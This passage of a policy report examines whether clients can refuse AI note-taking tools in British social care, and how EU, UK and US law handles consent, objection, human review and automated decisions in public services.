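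Workload can add pressure too. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) reports that its pilot cut the time spent on assessments and case notes by 63%. If writing up a visit by hand takes 100 minutes, each refusal adds about an hour to the worker's day. She can fit that in if her caseload stays the same. But Bruff, the Ada Lovelace researcher who spoke at the webinar, said some managers had set targets for how many people each worker must see now that she had the tool, and Camden expected its trial to allow more visits. Once a council has filled the saved hour with another client, the worker has to find extra time for every refusal. Morgan promised not to use the saved time in this way. He also let staff choose whether to use the tool, and about 300 of the 1,100 people his council trained use it regularly, so many still write notes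 without it.

A simple improvement would be to send the leaflet before the visit with a way to refuse by text or phone. The client could then ask a relative or advocate what they think, and decide without the worker watching.

### When several people are in the room

At a child protection conference, parents meet social workers, police, teachers and health staff to discuss whether a child needs a formal protection plan. A recording captures all of them and often includes information about people who aren't there, such as a former partner.

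Lambeth has the clearest rule for group meetings, which is that nobody uses the tool if anyone objects at the start. This gives a frightened parent the same veto as a police officer, but she has to use it in front of the professionals who are judging her. Dumfries and Galloway offers people a choice on home visits, but at office meetings, including those that plan a child's care, staff only tell them that the tool is on. Morgan says this is because the council is carrying out a public task and used to tell people about Dictaphones in the same way. The council's decision means that parents aren't offered a chance to refuse at a meeting where they may have a great deal to lose.

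The police have been more successful than residents at keeping AI note-taking tools out of meetings. Some forces ban the tools from meetings between officers, social workers and children because they doubt the tools' accuracy. Camden tells its staff not to use Magic Notes for safeguarding minutes if the Metropolitan Police are present, whereas a resident has to object to stop it being used.

Some councils avoid the problem by ruling out certain uses in advance. Camden bars the tool from assessments of mental capacity and from documents for the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who can't make their own. Other authorities let workers use such tools for statutory assessments if the person consents and the worker checks the result. Dumfries and Galloway even chose its adult protection team for the first pilot, partly because it had so many vacancies. As a result, clients in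 similar circumstances face different choices depending on where they live.

The offer is also harder to make when the client and social worker don't share a language. Camden's impact assessment suggests that the tool's translation feature may avoid the need for an interpreter. But the client needs to understand the explanation before the tool starts, so an interpreter called only when the software fails will arrive too late to help the client decide whether to consent.

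### Checking what the note says

The client in the suicidal thoughts case could have spotted the mistake at once, but neither Beam's template nor Conwy's leaflet offers clients a look at the draft before the worker files it. Reading the main points aloud at the end of a visit, or sending a copy for comment, would let the client check the notes against their own memory of what was said.

British law gives people the right to ask for their data. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* explains that this right covers recordings and transcripts as well as the finished notes, for as long as the organisation holds them. Once someone asks, the organisation should pause any deletion. People can also ask it to correct mistakes.

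Beam may delete a recording before the person can use it to challenge the assessment. If a 79-year-old man is visited on 1 March and receives his written assessment on 10 April, the recording that could settle a dispute about what he said will already be gone. Keeping every recording for longer would be a poor solution, because quick deletion protects his privacy. The council could instead send him the draft assessment within two weeks and tell him when the audio will be deleted.

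The client could also make his own recording. North Somerset tells staff that an adult with capacity may record a conversation for private use, openly or secretly, and that staff who act professionally have nothing to fear. Staff should note the recording in the client's file. Under the same guidance, people at formal safeguarding meetings can challenge minutes they think are factually wrong.

### The missing refusal figures

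None of these councils has given a figure for how often clients refuse. Essex managers were to act on low consent rates, so the council must have had some measure of them, but the minutes contain no numbers. Sandwell Council's *Magic Notes* (2025) asked the public for its views between January and April 2025, but no results appear to have been published. Morgan spoke only of "very few people expressing serious concern".

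Kent's pilot shows what is missing. In Beam's *From paperwork to people*, the company's chief executive reports that 29 staff made 366 recordings in eight weeks, and that clients were comfortable with the tool. Unity Insights, an outside firm, evaluated the pilot, and Kent has since given the tool to 1,100 staff. But the figures work out like this:

366 recordings / (29 staff × 8 weeks) ≈ 1.6 recordings per worker per week

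Kent's staff probably had more than two meetings a week, which would mean that many went unrecorded. Some clients may have refused, and some workers may never have asked. Clients had a choice in the first case but not in the second, and a count of recordings can't show how many meetings fall into each.

A council could log each time a worker offers the tool, each refusal and each recording that stops early, and publish the totals without turning them into targets. If few clients refuse, the council could test whether they are happy with the tool or are deferring to the worker by asking half of them in writing before the visit and the other half in person. If far more people refused in writing, the worker's presence would probably be discouraging refusals in person.

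### The NHS rule and a psychiatrist in Melbourne

NHS England takes a position close to Camden's. Its guidance covers care services as well as hospitals and doctors. When a tool takes notes for a person's own care, staff do not need explicit consent, but they must tell the person about it at the start of the session and respect an objection. If the person lacks capacity, staff should look for someone with legal authority to decide, then for any sign of an earlier objection, and otherwise act in the person's best interests.

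The guidance discloses more than the leaflets do. It warns patients that the notes might contain errors, and it asks staff to explain how an objection could affect care, for example by leaving less time to talk or producing less structured notes. This is hard to reconcile with Bristol's promise that saying no will have no effect. If the tool does help workers listen, refusing it puts the client at a small disadvantage even when nobody imposes a penalty. A council should promise that the client will get the same services, and admit that the worker may spend more of the visit writing.

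NHS England also expects that staff may not need to mention the tool every time once patients know about it. That would weaken people's ability to refuse at each meeting, because they depend on being reminded that they can. A person who accepted the tool for a conversation about grab rails may want to refuse it when the next visit turns to her marriage.

In Australia, some patients who refused AI note-taking had to go elsewhere. Josh Taylor reported in The Guardian in May 2026 that a Melbourne psychiatrist was turning away new patients who did not consent to it. *Off the Record* (2026), a study of the industry by the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, cites the story. The psychiatrist advised one such patient to seek a referral to someone else, according to Information Age's *Patients deserve right to refuse AI scribes, watchdog warns*. In August 2025, an AI expert who refused such a tool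 at her child's appointment was told she was "welcome to seek an alternative provider".

Pursuit's *We need to regulate the ‘Wild West’ of medical AI scribes* reports that Australia's regulator of health practitioners has said doctors may decline to see patients who refuse AI note-taking. A doctor in private practice can argue that she chooses her own working methods and that a new patient has lost nothing yet. This is less convincing when many doctors use the same methods, and nearly half of Australian general practitioners now use AI note-taking, according to Digital Rights Watch's *New report finds AI scribe industry operating with no meaningful oversight* (2026). If most of them made it a condition, a patient who refused would have to find a doctor who didn't require it. Digital Rights Watch wants patients to have a legal right to refuse the tool and still receive treatment.

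A British council, by contrast, has a legal duty to assess people who may need care and can't send them to a competitor. North Somerset has planned for social workers who need to record meetings because of a disability. If a client refuses and this gets in the way of the work, the council says staff should consider giving the case to another social worker.

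## European and British law: when consent counts and when a person can demand a human decision

A British council that lets clients refuse an AI note-taking tool often offers more than data protection law requires. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), or GDPR, which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU and rewrote the part on automated decisions in 2026. Under both versions, a public authority can usually process people's records without their consent, but it faces stricter rules when software alone makes an important decision about them.

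### Why public authorities can seldom rely on consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear action. Silence doesn't qualify, so a mother who never answered Allegheny County's Hello Baby postcard would not have consented under European rules. Article 7 requires the organisation to be able to prove that the person agreed and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

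The GDPR opens with numbered recitals, which explain its articles and guide the courts but aren't binding by themselves. Under Recital 42, people do not consent freely if they have no genuine choice or would suffer for refusing. Recital 43 adds that an organisation, particularly a public authority, should not rely on consent where a clear imbalance of power makes free consent unlikely.

The word "unlikely" leaves room for exceptions. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, gives the example of a town that emails residents about roadworks if they sign up. Residents who don't sign up lose no services and can find the same information on the town's website. A homeless woman who must accept a score to get a bed is in a very different position. The opt-in model in London, Ontario, is closer to the roadworks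 example.

An agency also takes a legal risk by asking for consent it can't validly get. If a court finds the consent invalid, the agency has used the records unlawfully, and under the Board's guidelines it can't switch to another justification afterwards.

### What agencies use instead, and the right to object

Consent is one of six legal bases in Article 6. Councils and welfare offices mostly rely on a legal obligation or on a public task, meaning work in the public interest that the law has given them. They need a further ground under Article 9 for special category data, which include health, ethnicity, religion and biometric data used to identify someone. Social care laws often provide that ground.

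The use of data must also be necessary for the task, so a client can dispute whether a council needs a predictive model to assess families.

An agency that uses public task as its legal basis for processing data can still offer clients a choice, as many councils do in their leaflets about AI transcription. Clients can then refuse because the council has promised to let them, and the council can withdraw that promise more easily than it could remove a legal right.

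The choice of legal basis also determines whether a person can stop the processing later:

| Legal basis | How a person can stop the processing |
|---|---|
| Consent | Withdraw it at any time, without giving a reason |
| Public task or legitimate interests | Object; the agency must stop unless it shows compelling grounds |
| Legal obligation | No right to object |

The right to object is in Article 21 of the GDPR, under *Right to object and automated individual decision-making*. The person must give reasons based on their own situation. The agency must then stop processing their data unless it shows compelling grounds that override their interests or needs the data for a legal claim. A woman whose former partner works in the office that holds her file has a strong objection. A general distrust of algorithms is a weaker reason because anybody could give it.

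Under Article 18, she can also ask the agency to restrict its use of her data while it considers her objection. The agency normally has a month to reply. But Article 21 doesn't entitle her to another route to the service, or to a place in a queue that the agency ranks by score.

### When software has made the decision

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for the right to apply. There must be a decision about a person, software alone must have made it, and it must change the person's legal position or affect them about as seriously. Refusing someone a social benefit changes their legal position.

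According to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, even software that applies simple if-then rules can make a decision in this sense, as long as it evaluates something about the person, which merely comparing a fingerprint does not do. On this reading, Article 22 would cover a care formula like the one in Arkansas but not a biometric match at a food distribution, even if a failed match left someone without food.

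Most disputes in social services are likely to concern the word "solely", because agencies usually have a worker somewhere in the process. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

Real review can be hard to achieve. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has published a handbook on AI and human rights. Its chapter *Accessibility and Quality of Care* warns that professionals may lack the time to question a system's recommendation, or may trust it over their own expertise. But Wildeman found that child welfare caseworkers seldom changed a decision to match a score. A regulator therefore has to look at how workers in a particular office use the results, since the written procedure may be misleading.

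The worker's signature matters less after a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation using it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman might have been unable to hold either company to account, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA could deny making the decision.

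The same gap could arise in social services when a company or another department calculates the score. But the court set no percentage for "strongly". Under Australia's new disability budgets, an official will sign a plan but be unable to change the calculated amount, so the calculation would easily meet that standard if European law applied there. Allegheny's hotline tool would be harder to judge, because supervisors have often overridden even its highest scores.

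### Exceptions and explanations

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person gives explicit consent. Welfare offices seldom act under a contract, and explicit consent raises the same problem of unequal power as ordinary consent, so they will mostly need a law that authorises such decisions.

For decisions under a contract or with consent, Article 22(3) guarantees that a person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The right to a human is least certain when a law authorises the decision. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, these "may include" human intervention. Recital 71 says that human intervention should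 be available in every case and that these decisions should not concern a child, but recitals are not binding.

Using special category data requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This affects many family and disability services because their files contain a lot of health information.

The same data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition. On that reading, an agency that fully automates a decision without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody complains, which protects people who don't know that their decision was automated.

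Clients who know that a decision was solely automated can ask how it was made, because the GDPR entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person. An organisation that claims a trade secret must put that claim before a court or regulator rather than refuse to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, Idaho officials could not have refused to explain their budget formula by calling it a trade secret.

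### The pending change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would drop the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions and list three situations in which organisations may take them. In SPCR's *Joint Business Statement* (2026), eleven business federations support this as a better fit for modern services and want to keep the safeguards in Article 22(3). *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, treats the proposal as weakening a key protection. The three situations match today's exceptions, so the immediate effect might be small. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and might allow agencies more under a list of permissions.

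National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, preferred to keep the prohibition. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise text, preserves the prohibition's structure and relaxes only the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This change would matter more to banks than to welfare offices.

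The Commission also wants to exempt organisations from some of their duties to tell people about their data. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a later compromise would deny that exemption to public authorities and to private bodies carrying out public tasks, so people dealing with them would still get the notice they need before they can object. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes another part of the Commission's package, which would let organisations refuse or charge for requests to see personal data if they judge the requests abusive. Depending on how the final text defines abuse, this could affect a client who repeatedly asks for her file during a dispute.

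The proposed changes are not yet law. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Four days later, the European Parliament had not adopted its own (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), and negotiations can't start until it does. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

### Britain's right of challenge

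The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the British GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

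| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data | Prohibited without a contract, a law or explicit consent | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
| Special category data | Needs explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Needs explicit consent for all the data used, or a contract or law plus a substantial public interest |
| Human intervention on request | Guaranteed for contract and consent; otherwise depends on the authorising law | Guaranteed for every significant solely automated decision |

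British clients do better in the last row of the table. An organisation that leaves a significant decision to software must give them information about it, let them comment, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result. These safeguards apply even when a law authorises the decision, but they mostly help after it has been made, and they help only people who use them.

The stricter British rules still cover much of social services, because they apply when a decision rests even partly on special category data. A family score that counts a mother's treatment for depression would fall under them, but rent arrears, benefit payments and earlier reports to child protection are not special categories in themselves. If a council deleted the health records from its model, clients would gain some privacy, but the council could then let software decide with fewer restrictions.

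The 2025 act created a legal basis called recognised legitimate interests, which covers purposes such as safeguarding vulnerable people. A charity or other organisation that relies on it can't leave a significant decision to software alone.

Article 22A keeps the test of meaningful human involvement and requires organisations to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, with Parliament's approval. These regulations could settle doubtful cases, but a government that wants faster automation could also use them to lower the standard. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

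The ICO's detailed advice, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), was published on 31 March and is still a draft. In mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* says the draft defines "decision" broadly. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* says it would require organisations to give people information about the specific decision made about them, so a standard paragraph about algorithms would not be enough. Councils need the final version because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

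Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a code of practice with more legal force (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice*, 2026).

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, while the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems. The act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The act's recitals mention social and housing assistance, so a tool like Allegheny's housing score would probably count as high-risk. A tool that selects families for a child abuse investigation may not, because an investigation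 is neither a benefit nor a service that the family has applied for. Fixed rules written entirely by people, like those in Arkansas, probably fall outside the act's definition of AI.

For high-risk systems in this category, the act sets out four protections that matter to clients:

- **Human oversight** (Articles 14 and 26): the agency must assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the system, and its design must let them disregard, override or stop it.
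- **Notice** (Article 26): the agency must tell people that it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help staff make them.
- **Impact assessment** (Article 27): before first using the system, a public body must record who could be harmed, how, and what it will do about it.
- **Explanation** (Article 86): a person can ask what part the system played in a decision that seriously affects her, and what the main elements of the decision were.

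The notice and explanation rules go further than Article 22 because they apply even when a worker genuinely makes the final decision. Parents scored by a tool of this kind could learn of it without first proving that the worker's review was a sham. But no article lets a client refuse the system or choose an assessment without it. A client who disagrees with the score can only try to persuade the worker to override it.

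Most of these duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments postponed them for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, says the delay gives the EU time to finish technical standards and guidance and to set up national authorities.

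It is unclear whether the delay affects the right to an explanation under Article 86. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which contain the duties on oversight, notice and impact assessment, but not Article 86. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are postponed. A client who demands an explanation under the act before December 2027 may therefore be told that no system officially counts as high-risk yet. Public authorities may have even longer to make older systems comply, since the 2024 text gave them until 2 August 2030.

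A ban in force since February 2025 prohibits scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics and using the result to treat them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. It prohibits some abuses of welfare data without requiring anyone to opt out.

### SyRI: a system stopped for everyone

Most of the rights in these laws help a person who knows about a system and has the energy to challenge it. In the Netherlands, civil society groups and a trade union instead challenged the law behind SyRI, a system that combined records from several public bodies to find possible welfare fraud. The government used it in poorer neighbourhoods. SyRI marked people as worth investigating, and the law did not require the authorities to tell them.

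In 2020 the Hague District Court ruled against the Dutch state over SyRI, a system for detecting fraud. The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a government interfere with private life only if the interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked. The court held that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance and had no binding effect. It didn't need to decide whether SyRI's risk reports were automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

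The Council of Europe uses the case to show that combining health, work and financial records can reveal the most intimate parts of someone's life. A UN expert on extreme poverty had warned the court that SyRI could discriminate against and stigmatise poor people. Letting individuals opt out would have been a poor remedy, because refusing a fraud check could itself look suspicious.

The ruling came from a court of first instance, concerned one Dutch law, and left room for a more open system. Article 8 also binds Britain, so a British court could draw on the reasoning but would not have to.

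British claimants have also won without relying on data protection or privacy law. Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare payment, used an automated monthly calculation that could count two pay packets in one month if an employer paid early because of a weekend. Some working parents lost part of their benefit as a result. The Council of Europe's handbook describes the system as AI, although the fault was in ordinary arithmetic. The government admitted that the calculation method was arbitrary but argued that redesigning the system would be too much work. In 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected that argument and found the approach irrational.

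### One family at number 74

Suppose 300 families are waiting for a council's intensive support, in which a worker visits twice a week, and 40 new places open each month. A model ranks the families by their rent arrears, the children's school absences, earlier reports to child protection, and whether a parent has been treated for depression. A social worker opens the top 40 files, spends about a minute on each and approves the list. Over a year, she changes who gets three of the 480 places.

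A mother at number 74 gets a letter saying the council can't help at present. She was treated for depression six years ago, after her husband died, and she thinks the model's assessment of her family is wrong.

A careful reviewer would also agree with a good model most of the time, so the worker's low rate of changes does not prove that her review is meaningless. The council could test it by putting ten families in the wrong places on the list and checking whether she notices before any letters go out. But even if she caught all ten, the council would learn little about this mother's case, because the worker opened only the top 40 files and nobody looked at number 74. The decision to refuse the mother intensive support was therefore solely automated, and going without that support is probably a significant effect.

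| Rule | In an EU city | In England |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The council probably relies on a public task, so she has no consent to withdraw | Same |
| Objection | She can ask the council to stop using her data and to pause meanwhile | Same |
| Automated decisions | Unlawful unless a law authorises it for a substantial public interest | Same, because the model uses health data |
| Human intervention | Guaranteed only if the authorising law provides it | Guaranteed on request |
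| AI Act | Notice and an explanation, from December 2027 for a new system | Doesn't apply |
| Private life (Article 8) | She can argue that the scheme is disproportionate | Same |

If no law authorises the decision, she can demand that the council stop deciding this way and have a person consider her case properly. In England, she can demand human intervention even if a law authorises the decision. The person reviewing her case should read the file, hear about her husband's death and be able to move her up the list. She can't demand a place, and the reviewer may arrive at the same result as the model.

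She can also ask for her records and have mistakes corrected. In both places, she is entitled to an explanation of how the model ranked her. Her objection may be harder to win. The council can argue that it must compare all 300 families in the same way, and she can answer that treatment from six years ago is weak evidence of what her children need now. If she wins, the council must leave her data out of the model, but data protection law does not specify how to compare her with the other 299 families.

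Her position would be weaker if the council improved its process. If a worker read all 300 files, phoned the families and moved a fifth of them up or down, the decision would no longer be solely automated, and she would lose the right to a new human decision under these rules. She could invoke SCHUFA if an outside company supplied the score and the worker still relied heavily on it, but the worker's many changes would count against her. This result is sensible for someone who wants a person to decide, but it doesn't help a mother who accepts the worker's judgement and objects to software processing her medical history at all.

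The English council could also delete the depression records and go back to approving the list in 40 minutes. It could then lawfully leave the ranking to the software if it offered the British safeguards. But by the time the mother learned of the decision and asked for a person to review it, other families would have taken that month's 40 places. For the right to human review to help her, the council would need to hold back a few places for families who succeed in a challenge.

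## United States rules: due process and the federal opt-out of 2024

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR, so people who want a human to decide their case must rely on other rules. The Constitution entitles people to a hearing when the government takes away certain benefits. For about four months, federal agencies also had to let people opt out of some AI systems in favor of a person. That duty could apply even when an official made the final decision, a situation that Europe's rules on solely automated decisions do not cover. But it never applied to the counties and states that run most social services.

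### Notice, reasons and a hearing

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments bar the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare payments. New York City had been stopping people's aid before offering them a full hearing. The Court held that the hearing had to come first, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal.

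Suppose a state plans to cut a disabled man's Medicaid home care from 40 hours a week to 25. Federal Medicaid rules hold states to the Goldberg standard, so the state must tell him in advance and give its reasons. He can appear in person, bring his own lawyer, present evidence and question the witnesses against him. Someone who took no part in the original decision must decide the case on the evidence and explain the result. If he asks for the hearing before the cut takes effect, he usually keeps his 40 hours in the meantime, though the state may try to recover the cost if he loses.

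These rights are harder to use against a formula. The man can question the nurse who assessed him, but she may not know how the formula turned her answers into 25 hours, as happened in Arkansas. He can't tell which answer to dispute from a notice that his "assessment result" has changed. Courts can require more than that, and in K.W. v. Armstrong they faulted Idaho for its unexplained notices and its unreliable formula.

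### How much procedure is enough

Six years after Goldberg, the Court took a more cautious line in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976). George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability payments after officials reviewed written medical evidence. The Court held that a hearing after the cut was enough, and told judges to weigh three things:

1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk
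3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court thought Eldridge's need was probably less urgent than that of welfare recipients, whose payments depend on having little other income. It also thought doctors' reports left less room for error than disputes about whether a witness was telling the truth.

Some judges read the test as a comparison of costs, in which a safeguard is due if:

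harm from a wrongful cut × reduction in the chance of one > cost of the safeguard

In an invented example, a wrongful cut deprives a person of $12,000 worth of care, and holding a hearing first lowers the chance of a wrongful cut from 6% to 2%. The hearing is worth 0.04 × $12,000 = $480 per case, so it is justified if it costs $400 but not if it costs $600. Courts rarely make this calculation so literally, and it leaves out harms with no obvious price, such as a man spending the day in bed because nobody came to lift him out.

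When software makes the mistake, publishing the formula may be a better safeguard than holding a hearing. If a coding error leaves diabetes out of the calculation, it could go unnoticed in a thousand separate hearings, but one lawyer with a copy of the formula could find it for everyone affected. Publishing the formula also costs very little. The Mathews test therefore strongly supports disclosure and testing.

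Due process gives much less support to a person who wants to refuse a formula that works. It protects people from losing a benefit unfairly, and someone who wins such a case gets a fairer procedure. The state can then correct the formula and use it on him again. A human reviews the result at his hearing, but he has no right to have a person set his hours of care from the start.

### Benefits people have and benefits they are waiting for

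Due process applies only if the government would deprive a person of life, liberty or property. The Supreme Court treats a public benefit as property only if the person has a legitimate claim of entitlement to it, which means more than needing the benefit or hoping to get it. The disabled man has a strong claim because he already receives the care and the law sets out who qualifies.

A homeless woman on Allegheny County's list is in a much weaker position because no law entitles her to one of the county's scarce homes. If her score places her too low to get one, she may have no constitutional right to reasons or a hearing, even though she could lose as much as he does. Applicants for programmes that must help everyone who qualifies fall in between. Many lower courts have given them some protection, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether they are entitled to it.

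Parents have a constitutional interest in keeping their children, so a county that removes a child has to justify it in court. A hotline score comes much earlier and can lead to an investigation. Courts do not generally treat an investigation as taking the child away, so a parent would struggle to use due process to demand the score.

Due process binds states and counties as well as the federal government, but usually not private charities, even those that get most of their money from the government.

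### A White House principle becomes a duty

The idea of opting out appeared in October 2022 in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five non-binding principles from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Under the principle on human alternatives, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a person "where appropriate", and to reach someone who can fix problems. Whether opting out was appropriate depended on people's reasonable expectations, on keeping services accessible and on preventing especially harmful effects. Under the Blueprint, consent could justify collecting data only where people could meaningfully give it.

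In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It required federal agencies, from 1 December 2024, to give people an easy way to refuse "rights-impacting" AI and have "a human alternative" instead, where practicable. AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision affecting someone's rights or access to services. The opt-out had to be prominent and accessible, and the memorandum described it as especially important where people would otherwise have trouble getting the service. Agencies also had to consult affected communities about how the opt-out would work.

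The White House illustrated the opt-out with airport security, where travellers could refuse facial recognition without being delayed or losing their place in line, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. Refusing is easy there because an officer can look at a passport instead. A housing score is harder to refuse because it determines the applicant's place in line for housing.

The exceptions left agencies considerable room:

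- An agency did not have to offer the opt-out where it was impracticable or conflicted with the law or government-wide guidance.
- Systems used only to deal with fraud, cybersecurity incidents or criminal investigations were exempt.
- An agency's chief AI officer could waive the duty if the human alternative would be less fair, for example by disadvantaging a racial group.
- The officer could also waive it if an opt-out would impose "undue hardship" on the agency.

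The fairness exception has some merit. Allegheny's old housing questionnaire favoured white applicants, so offering a similar one as the alternative could have made the service less equal. But fairness between groups is a different concern from one person's wish to refuse, and a better alternative might satisfy both. The hardship exception is more troubling, because an agency can create the hardship itself by replacing its caseworkers with software. Agencies did at least have to publish summaries of their waivers, with reasons, where the law allowed.

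The fraud exception made it unclear whether people could opt out of biometric matching, which agencies often justify as a protection against fraud. The World Privacy Forum (2024) noted that the memorandum counted biometrics among the uses that affect rights, which would normally trigger the opt-out. According to a footnote, other rules might still require agencies to offer a choice when they use biometrics to check someone's identity.

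### Two lists of required practices

On 3 April 2025 a new administration replaced the memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), in which Vought (2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster and "lessen the burden of bureaucratic restrictions". The opt-out duty had been in force for about four months, and agencies with an extension may never have had to meet it.

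The new memorandum merged AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one "high-impact" category. That category still includes AI that decides eligibility for important federal benefits, access to public housing or the allocation of care under public insurance. The number of required practices fell from 15 for AI that affects people's rights in 2024 to seven in 2025, though several of the seven combine older ones.

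| Required in 2024 | In the 2025 list |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Kept |
| Testing in real-world conditions | Testing before launch |
| Independent evaluation | Kept, as part of the impact assessment |
| Ongoing monitoring | Kept |
| Human review of the risks at least once a year | Periodic review, where feasible |
| Reducing new risks | Kept, as part of monitoring |
| Staff training | Kept |
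| Human oversight | Kept |
| Public notice in plain language | Missing, though agencies still publish an inventory of AI uses |
| Assessing and reducing unfair effects on groups | No separate duty; the impact assessment covers civil rights |
| Consulting affected communities | A way for users and the public to send feedback, where appropriate |
| Monitoring for discrimination | Kept in part, within general monitoring |
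| Telling people about adverse decisions made with AI | Missing |
| Human review and a remedy | Kept, "when appropriate" |
| Opt-out in favour of a human alternative | Missing |

The rules for pilot programmes keep a limited form of the opt-out. An agency can run a small pilot without following the seven practices if, among other conditions, people can opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed decision. A person may therefore have more choice during a pilot than after the agency adopts the system for everyone. Vought also says that using AI where people reasonably expect a human to be mainly responsible can create risk. This resembles the Blueprint's reasoning, but it does not require an agency to provide a human. Agencies can still offer an opt-out voluntarily.

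Some commentators saw mostly continuity. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found the similarities between the old and new guidance more striking than the changes, and an analyst quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* found more overlap than expected, despite "important things left out". That is a fair description of the rules on testing and oversight, which agencies apply among themselves. The protections removed were mainly for the person affected by the decision. She can still appeal, but the list no longer requires the agency to tell her that AI contributed to the refusal, and she can't avoid the system beforehand.

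No replacement for the 2025 memorandum appears to have followed.

### Counties, states and charities

Both memoranda bind federal agencies. If the Department of Veterans Affairs used AI to decide a veteran's benefits, they would cover the department and a contractor running the system for it. They do not cover Allegheny County when it scores a family, Arkansas when it sets hours of care, or a charity that runs a shelter. The 2025 memorandum expressly creates no rights for the public, so a veteran could complain if the agency ignored it but could not rely on the memorandum itself in court.

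The federal government could have extended the opt-out to local services through its grants. It already attaches conditions to that money, such as the rules that let homeless people refuse to answer questions. But in a footnote, OMB told agencies that they did not have to include the new practices in their criteria for financial assistance, and only encouraged them to consider it. The housing department could therefore go on funding a county's waiting list without checking whether anyone could refuse to be scored.

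In April 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services published an advisory plan for state and local governments that use automated systems to run public benefits. According to Perron and colleagues, the plan sorted uses into those presumed to affect rights and safety, those that might do so depending on how an agency carried them out, and those unlikely to. A state could use these categories to see how much care the department thought a planned system needed.

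The plan's present status is unclear. It grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and used the categories in M-24-10, both of which the Trump administration has since revoked. Brookings points out that revoking the order did not automatically undo what agencies had done under it. A state can still choose to follow the plan, but even in 2024 a client could not have used it to insist on a human decision.

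### New York: human review enacted twice and repealed twice

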